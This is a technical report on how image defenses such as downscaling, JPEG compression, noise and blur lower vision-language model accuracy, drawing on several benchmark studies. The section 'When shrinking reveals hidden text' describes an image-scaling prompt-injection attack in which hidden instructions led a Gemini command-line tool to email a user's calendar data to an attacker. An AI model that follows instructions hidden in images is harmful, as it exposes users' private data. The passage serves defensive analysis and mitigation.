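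Sarto and colleagues report how well caption scores detect a single wrong word. Each test pairs a correct caption with a copy that contains one error, and a score passes if it is higher for the correct caption. CLAIR, which uses GPT-3.5 to compare a caption with references but not with the image, passed 81.4% of the tests, fewer than CIDEr at 85.7%. FLEUR, which uses a version of LLaVA-1.5 that is given the image, passed 96.8%. CLAIR and FLEUR use different models, so access to the image may not explain the whole gap between them.

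A judge that looks at images needs the original image, since it may not see a digit that the defense has erased. For small print, a human-checked reference answer is safer than the judge's own reading.

### Guessing, floors and ceilings

Multiple-choice questions need no judge, but guesses raise the score. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k) × chance. Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

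(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four options, chance accuracy is 25%. Correcting for chance turns a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% into a fall from 73.3% to 60.0%, so the measured loss grows from 10 to 13.3 points. The correction makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare, but it doesn't make a loss easier to detect, because it multiplies the loss and its standard error by the same factor.

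Models rarely guess at random, even without the image. A question about the color of a banana in a photo, for example, is easy to answer without the photo. To measure how well a model does without images, the tester runs the same questions with the images removed. That score is roughly what accuracy would be if a defense destroyed every image.

If the baseline is barely above the image-free score, the model gains little from the images, so even severe damage lowers its score by only a few points (a floor effect). A baseline near 100% creates a ceiling effect. Most questions are easy for the model, so mild damage may not change any answers, and the score has little room to improve. Fu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 96.4% for Qwen2.5-VL on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, where people reach 98.1%. Severe damage still shows on such a test. Rotating the pages lowered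 the accuracy of another model, InternVL3-14B, from 90.9% to 35.2%. Detecting milder damage requires smaller print or harder questions.

### Questions that need the image

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models without images to separate benchmarks that depend on seeing from those that depend more on reasoning. Its main comparison covered nine open models and 49 kinds of image alteration, most at three strengths, for 133 settings in total. It used 869 questions from MMBench, which are mostly about what an image shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which are expert-level problems with ten options. The visual gain, the paper's term for the difference between scores with and without images, averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Without images, the models still answered about 24% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly, well above the 10% expected from random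 guessing.

An alteration can seem more or less harmful depending on the benchmark. Inverting the colors lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues also divide each loss by the visual gain to show how much of the benefit of having an image was lost. By this measure, inversion removed about 22% of the average benefit on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro, a much smaller relative difference.

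The ratio becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. For the smallest Qwen3-VL model, the gain on MMMU-Pro was 7.1 points, or about 38 questions. This model scored higher with altered images than with the originals in 74% of the settings. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that the model hardly relies on the images. A few unlucky answers in the run with the original images could have contributed, because all 133 comparisons share that run.

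Some of the alterations are also common defenses, including JPEG compression, noise, blur and downscaling. On MMBench, JPEG at quality 20 lowered scores by an average of 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 models. The mildest setting of "glass blur", which displaces nearby pixels, lowered scores by 8.1 points across the nine models. Enlarging images by interpolation lowered them by up to 33.9 points at the strongest setting. How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much a defense will lower scores on benign tasks. JPEG may lower scores more on invoices, because MMBench questions are mainly about objects, scenes and relations rather than small print.

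### Questions chosen because they respond

Many questions in a general benchmark get the same answer under every alteration, so they reveal little about which defense does more harm. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces BENCH-C, a test that leaves most of them out. The researchers ran 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks through three small models, with 19 types of image corruption at five strengths. For 1,750 questions, every model's answer varied with the strength of at least one corruption. The researchers selected 849 of these, favoring questions with highly variable answers and those least like the questions already chosen. The method selects for instability rather than difficulty, since a question that a model got wrong at every strength counted as unresponsive.

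Across 13 models, corruption broke 12.0% of the answers to the selected questions and repaired 4.8%, a net loss of 7.2 points. Selecting the questions makes the test more sensitive, but makes this figure a poor estimate of the average loss. If the 3,151 rejected questions had shown no net loss, the loss over all 4,000 would be 849/4,000 × 7.2, or about 1.5 points. The selection also shifted the mix of tasks toward charts, maps and web pages and away from questions about the general content of a scene. Sui and colleagues warn against reading their results as the natural frequency of failures.

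A set like BENCH-C is useful for comparing defenses and finding where they fail. To estimate the average performance loss on benign tasks, a deployer needs a random sample of the images and questions that users send. Selecting examples for a set like BENCH-C also favors answers that change easily for any reason, so running the undefended baseline twice is especially important.

Damage can show in a model's confidence before any answer changes. If the probability of the correct option falls from 95% to 55%, accuracy stays the same, but a little more damage could change the answer. Sui and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the options as well as the final answers. Among answers that stayed correct, confidence fell by an average of only about 2 percentage points. Some commercial services don't provide these probabilities, and estimating them requires asking each question many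 times.

### A small task set

The tasks below run from the coarsest detail to the finest.

| Task | Finest detail needed | Main score | Also record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of everyday photos | Whole objects | Coverage of the reference content | Invented objects, caption length |
| Multiple-choice questions about attributes and counts | Parts of objects | Chance-corrected accuracy | Score without images |
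| Questions about signs and labels | Words in large print | Exact match | Score without images |
| Calculations from charts | Axis labels and data values | Exact match, or a tolerance set in advance | Separate transcription of the values |
| Clicking on screenshots | Small icons and buttons | Click accuracy | Size of the target |
| Invoices and serial numbers | Single strokes and decimal points | Exact match for each marked value | Invented or missing values |

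The order depends on the images, since the letters on a distant shop sign may be smaller than those on an invoice. For each question, the tester should record the height in pixels of the detail needed to answer it, at native resolution and after any resizing by the provider. Grouping the results by height then shows how small a detail must be before the defense damages it.

The results for each task should stay separate, even if the deployer also computes an average. Suppose a defense lowers clean accuracy by 12 points on invoices, which make up 5% of a service's requests, and by 0.5 points on ordinary photos, which make up the rest. The average drop is about 1.1 points, but the model gets roughly one more invoice in every eight wrong.

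## What downscaling costs

The height of the letters after downscaling predicts the damage better than the size of the image does. A poster scanned at 1,000 pixels wide may be readable, while a page of footnotes at the same width may be illegible. The damage from a downscaling defense is also hard to isolate, because the provider or the model often resizes the image again.

### How an image shrinks

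Downscaling first applies a low-pass filter to remove detail too fine for the new image, usually by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It then takes one value from the smoothed image for each new pixel. The finest pattern that pixels can show is alternating dark and light lines, which repeats every two pixels. If an image shrinks to a third of its width, patterns that repeat in fewer than six original pixels are too fine for the new image, and the filter should fade them to gray.

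Downscaling without a smoothing filter can turn fine patterns into false ones, an effect called aliasing. If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, sampling every second pixel gives solid black or solid white, depending on where the sampling starts. Sampling every third pixel gives alternating black and white again, but each stripe now stands for three original pixels, so the pattern is three times too coarse. In text, a thin stroke may vanish or thicken depending on where the samples fall. With a filter, the stroke fades instead. For example, averaging over three pixels turns a black line one pixel wide on white paper into a light gray of 170 on the scale from 0 to 255.

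*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits on attacks that exploit downscaling, lists three main downscaling methods. To make each new pixel, nearest-neighbor copies one original pixel, bilinear blends four, and bicubic blends 16. If an image shrinks to an eighth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 64 original ones, so even basic bicubic ignores three quarters of the image. Anti-aliased versions avoid this by blending more pixels the more the image shrinks. Common software libraries differ in how they handle anti-aliasing and align the samples, so "bicubic, 1,000 pixels wide" can describe several images. Testers should therefore record the library, its version and the filter.

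### Following one line of print

Suppose a scanned A4 page is 3,000 pixels wide, with small print 20 pixels high. A defense that shrinks the page to 1,000 pixels wide reduces the print to about 6.7 pixels high. Strokes that were 2 pixels thick become thinner than one pixel and blend into the paper. At 256 pixels wide, the size some diffusion purifiers require, the print would be about 1.7 pixels high.

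The page then reaches the provider, which may shrink it again. The table shows the calculated print height under Anthropic's and OpenAI's documented limits, with and without the defense.

| Model and setting | Main limit | Print height without defense | Print height with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1,568 tokens | 6.2 pixels | 6.2 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 tokens | 10.8 pixels | 6.7 pixels |
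| gpt-6-astra, "low" | 512 × 512 pixels | 2.4 pixels | 2.4 pixels |
| gpt-6-astra, "high" | 2,500 patches | 8.9 pixels | 6.7 pixels |
| gpt-6-astra, "original" | 65,535 pixels on the long edge; rejects images above 30,000 patches | 20 pixels | 6.7 pixels |

With an older Claude model, the service shrinks the page to 924 pixels wide whether or not the defense has already shrunk it to 1,000. The defense adds only an extra round of resampling, so its measured loss on benign tasks would probably be close to zero. With gpt-6-astra at the "original" setting, the same defense shrinks the print to a third of its height. A deployer who tested the defense on the Claude model and then switched to gpt-6-astra would miss most of the damage.

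These limits change. In October 2025, Anthropic documented a single limit of 1,568 pixels or about 1,600 tokens. OpenAI's default setting, "auto", behaves like "high" for gpt-5.4 but like "original" for gpt-5.5 and gpt-6-astra. If a deployer moved from gpt-5.4 to gpt-5.5 without changing any code, the undefended print would grow from 8.9 to about 18 pixels while the defended print stayed at 6.7, so the clean cost could rise even though the defense was the same. The setting names are also an unreliable guide to token use, since "low" can use more tokens than "high" for gpt-5.4.

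The test log therefore needs the final pixel size of every image as well as the size the defense requested. Anthropic publishes code that calculates the final size for Claude. The service pads the right and bottom edges with blank space to a multiple of 28 pixels, so a page of 924 by 1307 becomes 924 by 1316, but the print stays the same size. Developers can have the service reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it, which guarantees that the model receives the size in the log. Agents also need the final size to map clicks back to the original screen.

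AWS says that Amazon's Nova models scale images up or down depending on their shape and original resolution. Enlarging a defended image spreads the remaining detail over more pixels but cannot restore what the defense removed.

Models that people run themselves have similar limits in their settings. For *MindVL*, a model built much like Qwen2.5-VL, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried 24 combinations of minimum and maximum image size to find which gave the best benchmark accuracy. The maximums ranged from about 1 million to about 6.4 million pixels, which would make the print on the A4 page between 5.6 and 14.2 pixels high. The search was useful because test images can differ in resolution from training images. A published score may therefore come from a resolution chosen to suit the benchmark, which the tester's own baseline would not match.

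### How accuracy falls

*MM-OptBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of several scales. It contains 780 planning problems, such as routing vehicles or scheduling machines. The model reads the rules as text and takes much of the data from tables, maps and diagrams. It then writes a mathematical formulation and a program to solve it. The score depends on whether the program finds a correct solution, so one misread distance or capacity can make the answer wrong.

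The researchers scaled each image's width and height by the same factor, without cropping or sharpening. They kept the prompts, file format and evaluation code unchanged and reran the models on the original images for comparison.

| Scale | Pixels kept | Qwen3-VL-Plus | Qwen-VL-Max | GLM-4.5V | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 12.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 20.8% | 15.5% | 14.0% | 16.8% |
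| 0.6 | 36% | 19.4% | 15.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Discarding 64% of the pixels lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average, and the next step down lowered it by another 4.6. At a scale of 0.2, the models lost 85% of their original accuracy. The apparent gain at 0.8 is weak evidence that slight shrinking helps. For Qwen-VL-Max, the gain is about eight problems, and the standard error of the paired difference would be 0.8 points even if only 5% of its answers had changed.

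The losses in points look small partly because the baseline is low. In a separate test of six models, including these three, supplying the exact data as text raised accuracy from 29.4% to 51.7%, so almost half of the attempts failed even when the models didn't need to read anything from an image. The same reading errors would probably lower accuracy by more points on a task that the models otherwise do well.

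van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, tested reading more directly. They turned 1,085 multiple-choice questions into images at 50, 100 and 200 dots per inch (DPI), using three fonts, and checked that people could still read the text at 50. Because they rendered the text afresh at each resolution instead of shrinking a finished image, the test measures the effect of small letters without that of a resampling filter. These are the text-reading scores for five of the nine models in the comparison:

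| Model | 200 DPI | 100 DPI | 50 DPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.3% | 92.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.9% | 95.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.1% | 95.9% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 96.3% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.6% | 89.1% | 88.9% |

None of the nine models lost more than 2.1 points when resolution dropped from 200 to 100 DPI. When it dropped from 100 to 50, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost 35 points and InternVL3-14B lost practically none. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens at every resolution, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged only 104 at 50 DPI. The drop in token count may explain part of the loss for some models, but the experiment did not vary token count separately from resolution.

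The study also measured how often a model gave the same answer to a question presented as text and as an image. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this consistency fell from 76.3% at 200 DPI to 74.4% at 100 DPI and 53.6% at 50 DPI. For GPT-5-mini, it fell from 83.6% to 82.7% and then 71.5%. That is a loss of 12.1 points, compared with 7.5 points for its reading score.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Reading, Not Thinking*, where they rendered ARC, a set of school science questions, as images. Most of the seven models stayed accurate until the images were reduced below half their original resolution, when accuracy fell sharply. InternVL3.5, which has a component that adapts to image resolution, did not follow this pattern. A compact version of the page in 10-point type did better than versions with more pixels, so the number of pixels alone does not determine accuracy.

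### When context cannot help

A model that can't make out every letter of "invoice" can guess the word from its other letters and the rest of the page, but it has no such help with a serial number. To remove context, *Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs* (Inoue, 2025) showed models single kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. It used 100 characters of varying visual complexity, each at 40, 20, 15 and 10 pixels. For 10-point type, these sizes correspond roughly to scans at 300, 150, 112.5 and 75 pixels per inch.

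At 300 pixels per inch, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were about as accurate as Microsoft's Azure text reader, a conventional recognition program. Below 150, they were less accurate. Azure could still identify more of the characters, so some of the lost accuracy reflects the models' limits. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Azure requires images of at least 50 by 50 pixels, so Inoue padded smaller ones.

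The 150-pixel threshold does not apply directly to other scripts. Many kanji have more strokes in the same space than a Latin letter or a digit, and the test used only one font. However, the correlation between a character's complexity and the number of misreadings was weak, at most 0.28. GPT-4o misread some characters at every size, including the simple character for "one", which it usually read as a hyphen. Inoue suggests specialized preprocessing or a dedicated text reader for passwords, ID numbers and amounts of money. A deployer who has to shrink images could send such fields to a separate reader at native resolution.

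### A loss that is partly an artifact

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the FontBench benchmark to test whether models can identify how text looks. The benchmark has 250 images, each with four multiple-choice questions about the font's family, size, style and color. Three models were tested with the images at a quarter, half, one and two times their original scale. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both lost more than 12 points at quarter scale, and GPT-5.2 also lost 4.4 points at double scale. Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 49.7% and 51.9% at all four scales.

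One question in four asks how large the text is, and resizing the image changes how large it looks. This may explain part of the loss that led Zhou and colleagues to conclude that the two stronger models are tuned to the resolutions they saw in training. Accuracy on the text-size questions fell to the 25% expected from guessing, for both models at quarter scale and for GPT-5.2 at double scale. GPT-5.2 had answered 50% of them correctly in the main test, so the fall to 25% lowered its overall score by about 6 points. That is roughly half of its loss at quarter scale and more than its entire loss at double scale, where its recognition of font families improved.

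Qwen3-VL-8B's steady score is also weak evidence of robustness. Apart from color, which it recognized almost perfectly, the model averaged about 35% in the main test, so its score could fall only about 10 points before reaching chance. FontBench is useful for deployers who check brand designs, but it provides little evidence of how much downscaling impairs reading. Testers who resize images should first remove questions whose correct answer depends on the scale.

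### Where the fall begins

In the tests of planning problems and text reading, accuracy for most models stays nearly flat at first as images shrink, then drops steeply. This would make sense if a model needs letters to be a certain number of pixels tall to identify them. Shrinking does little harm while the letters are above that height, and if most of the text on a page is the same size, most of it becomes unreadable at about the same scale.

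Suppose a model can only read letters at least 8 pixels high. A 12-pixel chart label becomes unreadable below a scale of 0.67, while a 40-pixel heading stays readable down to 0.2. At a scale of 0.5, a test made of headings would show no loss of accuracy, while one made of labels would show a severe loss. A test that mixed the two would show a moderate average loss, which wouldn't describe the effect on either kind of text.

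The effect of downscaling depends on the model as much as on the text. On the same images at 50 DPI, the reading scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were nearly 38 points apart. A figure such as "shrinking to 1,000 pixels lowers accuracy by 2 points" therefore holds only for one model and one mix of text sizes. Plotting accuracy against the height of the letters after downscaling makes results easier to transfer to other documents, but the curve still has to be measured separately for each model.

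Testing at evenly spaced scales can miss the point where accuracy starts to fall. In *MM-OptBench*, the average accuracy of the three models starts to fall somewhere between scales of 0.6 and 0.4, so a setting of 0.5 could have almost no effect or already reduce accuracy substantially. A tester can start with a few widely spaced scales and then add more where accuracy begins to drop. The deployed scale should be somewhat above that point, because users will send pages with smaller print than the test set contains.

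Performance may also stay flat across a range of image sizes because the service resizes images itself. If a provider shrinks every image to 900 pixels wide, a defense that reduces a 3,000-pixel-wide scan to 2,400 or 1,800 will appear to have no effect on performance. Distinguishing this from a model that reads small print well requires knowing the size of the images the model receives.

### When shrinking reveals hidden text

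Downscaling can also create a threat that was not visible in the original image. When a resizing method gives some pixels much more weight than others, those pixels largely determine the smaller image. An attacker who controls them can make a picture that looks harmless to the user at full size but contains a written instruction in the smaller version the model receives.

Trail of Bits demonstrated such attacks on several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone. In the command-line tool, the hidden instruction led the model to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken image and was configured to approve actions without asking the user. The attack has to match the system's resizing method, so the researchers first had to identify which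 one each product used.

A deployer who adds downscaling to defend against pixel perturbations could therefore expose the model to hidden written instructions. A test on clean images would not detect this, because ordinary pictures contain no hidden text. Anti-aliasing should make hiding text harder, since more of the original pixels then affect the downscaled image, but Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of resizing method.

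Trail of Bits' first recommendation is to avoid downscaling and limit upload dimensions instead. That rules out downscaling as a defense, and a limit below 3,000 pixels would also reject the 3,000-pixel scan. Where a system does transform images, the company recommends showing users exactly what the model will receive, including in command-line tools and APIs. A filter that searches images for suspicious text must also check that final version, because the text may appear only after the last resize. A preview does not help when an agent works unattended, so the company considers the strongest protection to be a design in which text in an image cannot trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

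## What compression, noise and blur cost

JPEG compression, coarser color values, noise and blur all leave the pixel dimensions of an image unchanged. The model receives as many tokens as before, so a log of image sizes, which helps explain losses from downscaling, can't be used to detect losses from these treatments. The damage depends on contrast as well as size. Pale gray print can vanish under a treatment that leaves black print of the same height readable.

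### How JPEG removes detail

A JPEG encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two color channels. Many encoders then halve the width and height of the color channels, because people notice blurred color less than blurred brightness. Black text on white loses almost nothing at this step, but thin red lettering on a green background of similar brightness can smear because only the color channels separate the letters from the background.

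Next, the encoder divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform. This turns each block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. One coefficient represents the block's average, and the others range from slow changes across the block to stripes about a pixel wide. The transform is reversible. The main loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient by an entry in a quantization table and rounds to a whole number. To display the image, a decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same entries. The entries are generally larger for finer patterns, so rounding is coarsest for fine detail.

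The coefficient for the finest vertical stripes has an entry of 61 in the JPEG standard's example table, which common software uses for brightness at quality 50. If an attacker raises or lowers each pixel in a block by 8 at random, this coefficient typically changes by about 8 too. Dividing 8 by 61 gives 0.13, which rounds to 0, so this part of the perturbation disappears. If the block instead shows white paper with a vertical hairline in its fourth column, one pixel wide and 20 levels darker than the paper, the hairline contributes about 28 to the same coefficient. Dividing 28 by 61 gives 0.46, which also rounds to 0.

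At quality 50, the hairline still survives because its coarser coefficients are large compared with their table entries. Its pixels, originally 235 on paper of 255, are about 236 after compression. At quality 20, nearly all of its coefficients round to 0, leaving a smudge two pixels wide with a value of about 249, which is hard to tell from blank paper.

Rounding can also enlarge a perturbation. If the hairline contributes 28 and the attacker adds 8, the total of 36 divided by 61 is 0.59, which rounds to 1, so the decoder restores a coefficient of 61. An attacker who knows the quantization table can search for such cases, so JPEG protects less well against adaptive attacks.

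### Why a quality number is not enough

The quality setting, usually a number from 1 to 100, controls how an encoder scales its quantization tables. The JPEG standard does not define this scale, and the file stores the tables instead of the number. In libjpeg, a widely used library, a table entry of 61 becomes 18 at quality 85, 31 at quality 75 and 153 at quality 20. Other encoders may start from different tables, scale them differently or keep the color channels at full size, so "quality 75" can refer to different transformations.

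The result also depends on whether compression happens before or after the provider shrinks the page. A block always covers 8 by 8 pixels, so a letter 40 pixels high spans five blocks, while the same letter shrunk to 8 pixels fits into one.

The effect of compression also depends on the source file. When Vanhuynegem re-encoded driving photographs at quality 85, the files grew by nearly a fifth per pixel. The originals were already more heavily compressed JPEGs, so re-encoding them at a higher quality took more data without restoring any detail. For a result to be reproducible, a tester needs to record the encoder and its version, the quality, the color subsampling, the image size at compression and the source format.

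### Bit depth, noise and blur step by step

Bit-depth reduction rounds every color value to the nearest of a few levels. With 8 levels per channel, the allowed values are 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. A value of 120 becomes 109. If an attacker raises it to 124, it still becomes 109, so the change disappears. But if the attacker raises it to 128, it becomes 146, so a change of 8 grows to 37.

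Pale lettering with a value of 240 becomes 255 and disappears against white paper, however large the letters are, while lettering at 230 becomes 219 and stands out more. A test of bit-depth reduction should therefore include pale print, grayed-out buttons and charts whose legends use similar colors, because black text on white would reveal almost none of these effects.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s/255 adds a random number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero to every color value, and clips the result to the range 0 to 255. With s = 8, about two thirds of the values move by 8 or less. The attacker's perturbation remains, but the noise may disrupt its effect on the model.

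Large shapes withstand noise better because random changes cancel out over many pixels. If the noise in each pixel has standard deviation s, the noise in the average of n pixels has standard deviation s/√n. With s = 25, the average over a mark of 2 by 2 pixels has noise of 12.5, so a model could easily miss the mark if it is only 20 levels darker than the paper. For a mark of 10 by 10 pixels, the noise falls to 2.5. Each run of this defense draws new noise, so a decimal point may be unreadable in one run and readable in the next. Testers should therefore average the drop in benign-task performance over several draws per image.

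Gaussian blur averages nearby pixels with weights that follow a bell curve. It resembles the smoothing step of downscaling but keeps the number of pixels the same. A black line one pixel wide on white paper fades to a gray of about 153 when the blur's standard deviation is 1 pixel, and to about 230 when it is 4 pixels. The milder blur also shrinks independent random changes of 8 per pixel to about 2.3, because neighboring changes partly cancel. A perturbation made of broad, smooth patches would mostly survive.

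### Mild compression of everyday photos

Vanhuynegem tested 12 conditions, including an unaltered baseline, on four commercial models. The main dataset, VQA-MHUG, contains 3,990 questions about everyday photographs, and the score gives partial credit for agreement with ten human answers. Two of the models answered only a 500-question subset. All comparisons with the baseline are paired.

The table shows the clean cost in points for four of the conditions, with 99% intervals in brackets. WebP is a newer compression format.

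| Treatment | gpt-realtime-mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash (500 questions) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (500 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0.5 (−1.0 to 1.8) | 0.3 (−0.7 to 1.1) | −1.5 (−4.3 to 0.9) | 0.0 (−2.4 to 2.4) |
| WebP, quality 85 | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.5) | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.3) | −1.7 (−4.0 to 1.2) | 0.1 (−2.4 to 2.5) |
| Grayscale | 6.8 (5.1 to 8.4) | 6.2 (5.0 to 7.4) | 4.8 (1.4 to 8.6) | 8.7 (5.1 to 12.5) |
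| Shrinking to 100 × 100 pixels | 6.6 (4.7 to 8.5) | 23.5 (21.4 to 25.1) | 2.5 (−1.9 to 6.2) | 16.3 (11.9 to 21.1) |

All four JPEG intervals include zero, but that alone does not show that the loss is negligible. Vanhuynegem sets 1 point as the largest acceptable loss where accuracy comes first. A non-inferiority test with that margin needs only a 90% interval. Converted to 90%, the published intervals have upper ends of about 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.2 for Gemini, so both models pass. The upper ends for gpt-realtime-mini and Claude are about 1.4 and 1.5, so the data do not rule out a loss above 1 point for either model.

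The other two datasets add little evidence. On 500 open-ended questions, answers scored by a language model averaged 0.745 with JPEG compression and 0.738 without it. The driving-scene dataset has only 24 questions.

These results support compressing everyday photos at JPEG quality 85, the only JPEG quality in the main comparison. An image can keep its geometry and still lose content that a task needs, so the thesis is wrong to argue that compression "cannot discard task-relevant content" because it leaves the geometry alone. In the thesis's own results, converting images to grayscale preserved their geometry but lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, presumably because some questions depend on color. Compression harsh enough to erase a digit would likewise lower accuracy on questions about that digit.

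The same loss of detail also affected the models differently. When the photos were shrunk to 100 by 100 pixels, GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as many points as gpt-realtime-mini, whose baseline was lower (75.6% against 88.3%). This is probably because GPT-5.4 had been using details that the weaker model already missed. Baseline accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Gemini started at 86.5% and lost only 2.5 points.

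In a separate experiment, Vanhuynegem ran 50 questions through gpt-realtime-mini ten times under each condition. For about 38% of the question-condition pairs, the model was right in some runs and wrong in others. Many of the answers that appear to change because of a treatment in a single run would therefore have changed without it.

### Heavy compression and text

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested much harsher settings in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, with JPEG qualities of 1, 3, 5 and 6. They used 11 compression methods, nine open models and seven benchmarks, for more than a million compressed images in total. One benchmark, OCRBench, tests text reading on 1,000 images and is scored out of 1,000.

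With the older model Qwen-Chat-7B, the four qualities gave these results on OCRBench:

| JPEG quality | Bits per pixel | Total score | Text recognition | Questions about text in scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.62 | 311 | 68 | 119 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 280 | 57 | 108 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 202 | 39 | 85 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 173 | 31 | 78 |

JPEG compression lowered the score by an average of 236.3 points, which together with these scores implies an uncompressed baseline of roughly 480. The model therefore lost about 40% of its score at quality 5 and nearly 60% at quality 3, although the files at quality 3 were only 8% smaller. Between quality 6 and quality 1, scores fell by more than half on text recognition and by about a third on questions about text in scenes. The drop on scene questions may be smaller because the surrounding scene helps a model guess a word it cannot read letter by letter.

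File size predicts these losses poorly. The same four JPEG quality settings produced only 0.19 to 0.27 bits per pixel on the photographs in POPE, another benchmark, less than half as much as on OCRBench. With ELIC, a neural-network compression method, Qwen-Chat-7B scored 467 on OCRBench, close to the implied baseline. ELIC used 0.28 bits per pixel, less than half as much as the best JPEG setting.

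Few deployers would choose a JPEG quality of 6. At quality 20, a corruption benchmark described earlier found average losses below 1 point on general questions about images, and at quality 85, the Delft thesis found no loss on everyday photos. Deployers would be most likely to set a defense between 20 and 85, but none of these three studies measured how well models read small print in that range, so it needs to be tested on the deployer's own documents.

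Some of the loss occurs because the model is not adapted to compressed images, even though the information is still there. To estimate how much, Zhang and colleagues retrained the vision encoder of a Qwen2.5-VL model on compressed images. Heavy JPEG compression had lowered the model's score on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, from 86.2 to 49.9. Retraining raised it to 79.4, recovering about four fifths of the loss. On SEEDBench, a broader set of multiple-choice questions, retraining recovered only 3.75 of the 13.25 points lost. Better training might recover more, so these results are lower limits on the recoverable share.

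A company that rents a model through an API can't retrain it, so both the recoverable and unrecoverable parts of the loss count toward its clean cost. The distinction still matters when the company switches models, because a new model trained on more compressed images might regain the recoverable part but couldn't read digits that compression had erased.

### Noise and general ability

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) compared clean images with noisy ones on *MM-Vet*, a benchmark that combines object recognition, text reading, spatial reasoning and mathematics. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 1.

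| Model | Clean images | Noisy images | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 59.9 | 54.4 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.0 | 31.3 | 1.7 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 26.7 | 24.0 | 2.7 |

MM-Vet has only 218 questions. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be 2 points. The loss for InternVL2 would then be clear, while the other two losses could be due to chance.

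Noise also made toxic responses more common, which an accuracy test would not detect. When Wang and colleagues gave the models 1,200 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, adding noise to the accompanying images raised the share of toxic responses from 34.8% to 44.1% for MiniGPT-4 and from 50.5% to 57.2% for InternVL2. A deployer who adds noise to protect a model should therefore also check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

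Training on noisy images can reduce the effect of noise without reducing the total loss in performance on benign tasks. After Wang and colleagues retrained InternVL2 on noisy images and safety examples, noise lowered its score by 3.7 points instead of 5.5. But retraining had also lowered its score on clean images from 59.9 to 56.2. With noise, the retrained model scored 52.5 and the original scored 54.4, so the total loss relative to the original undefended model rose from 5.5 to 7.4 points. Retraining did provide some protection, as the model produced far less toxic text.

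### Blur, JPEG and the look of letters

Zhou and colleagues applied noise, blur, JPEG compression and rotation to the images of FontBench, their test of typography, each at one mild and one harsh setting. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three models on clean images, had the largest losses, dropping 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression.

Overall accuracy understates the loss under blur, because color questions make up a quarter of the test and models still answered more than 90% of them correctly on badly degraded images. A model that recognized every color and guessed everything else would score about 44%. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 66.7% to 49.4%, so blur removed about three quarters of its lead over such a model. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% in all conditions, but as in the downscaling test, its lead was small to begin with.

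Zhou and colleagues conclude that the most capable models are the most fragile, because they rely on fine details of the letters. The results are consistent with that explanation. But even at its worst under blur, Gemini 3 Flash scored about as well as Qwen3-VL-8B, so the results do not show that the weaker model is the better choice for degraded images. FontBench scores are also weak evidence of how well models read text, since a blurred word can still be legible when its font is unrecognizable.

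### When damage appears to help

Mild JPEG compression raised GPT-5.2's FontBench score from 53.5% to 61.8%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that compression smooths away fine noise that had interfered with the model. However, the images were clean computer renderings, and GPT-5.2 had scored 59.9% on uncompressed images in the main test, which would make the gain 1.9 points instead of 8.3. With FontBench's 1,000 questions, the 95% interval around a single score is about 3 points either way.

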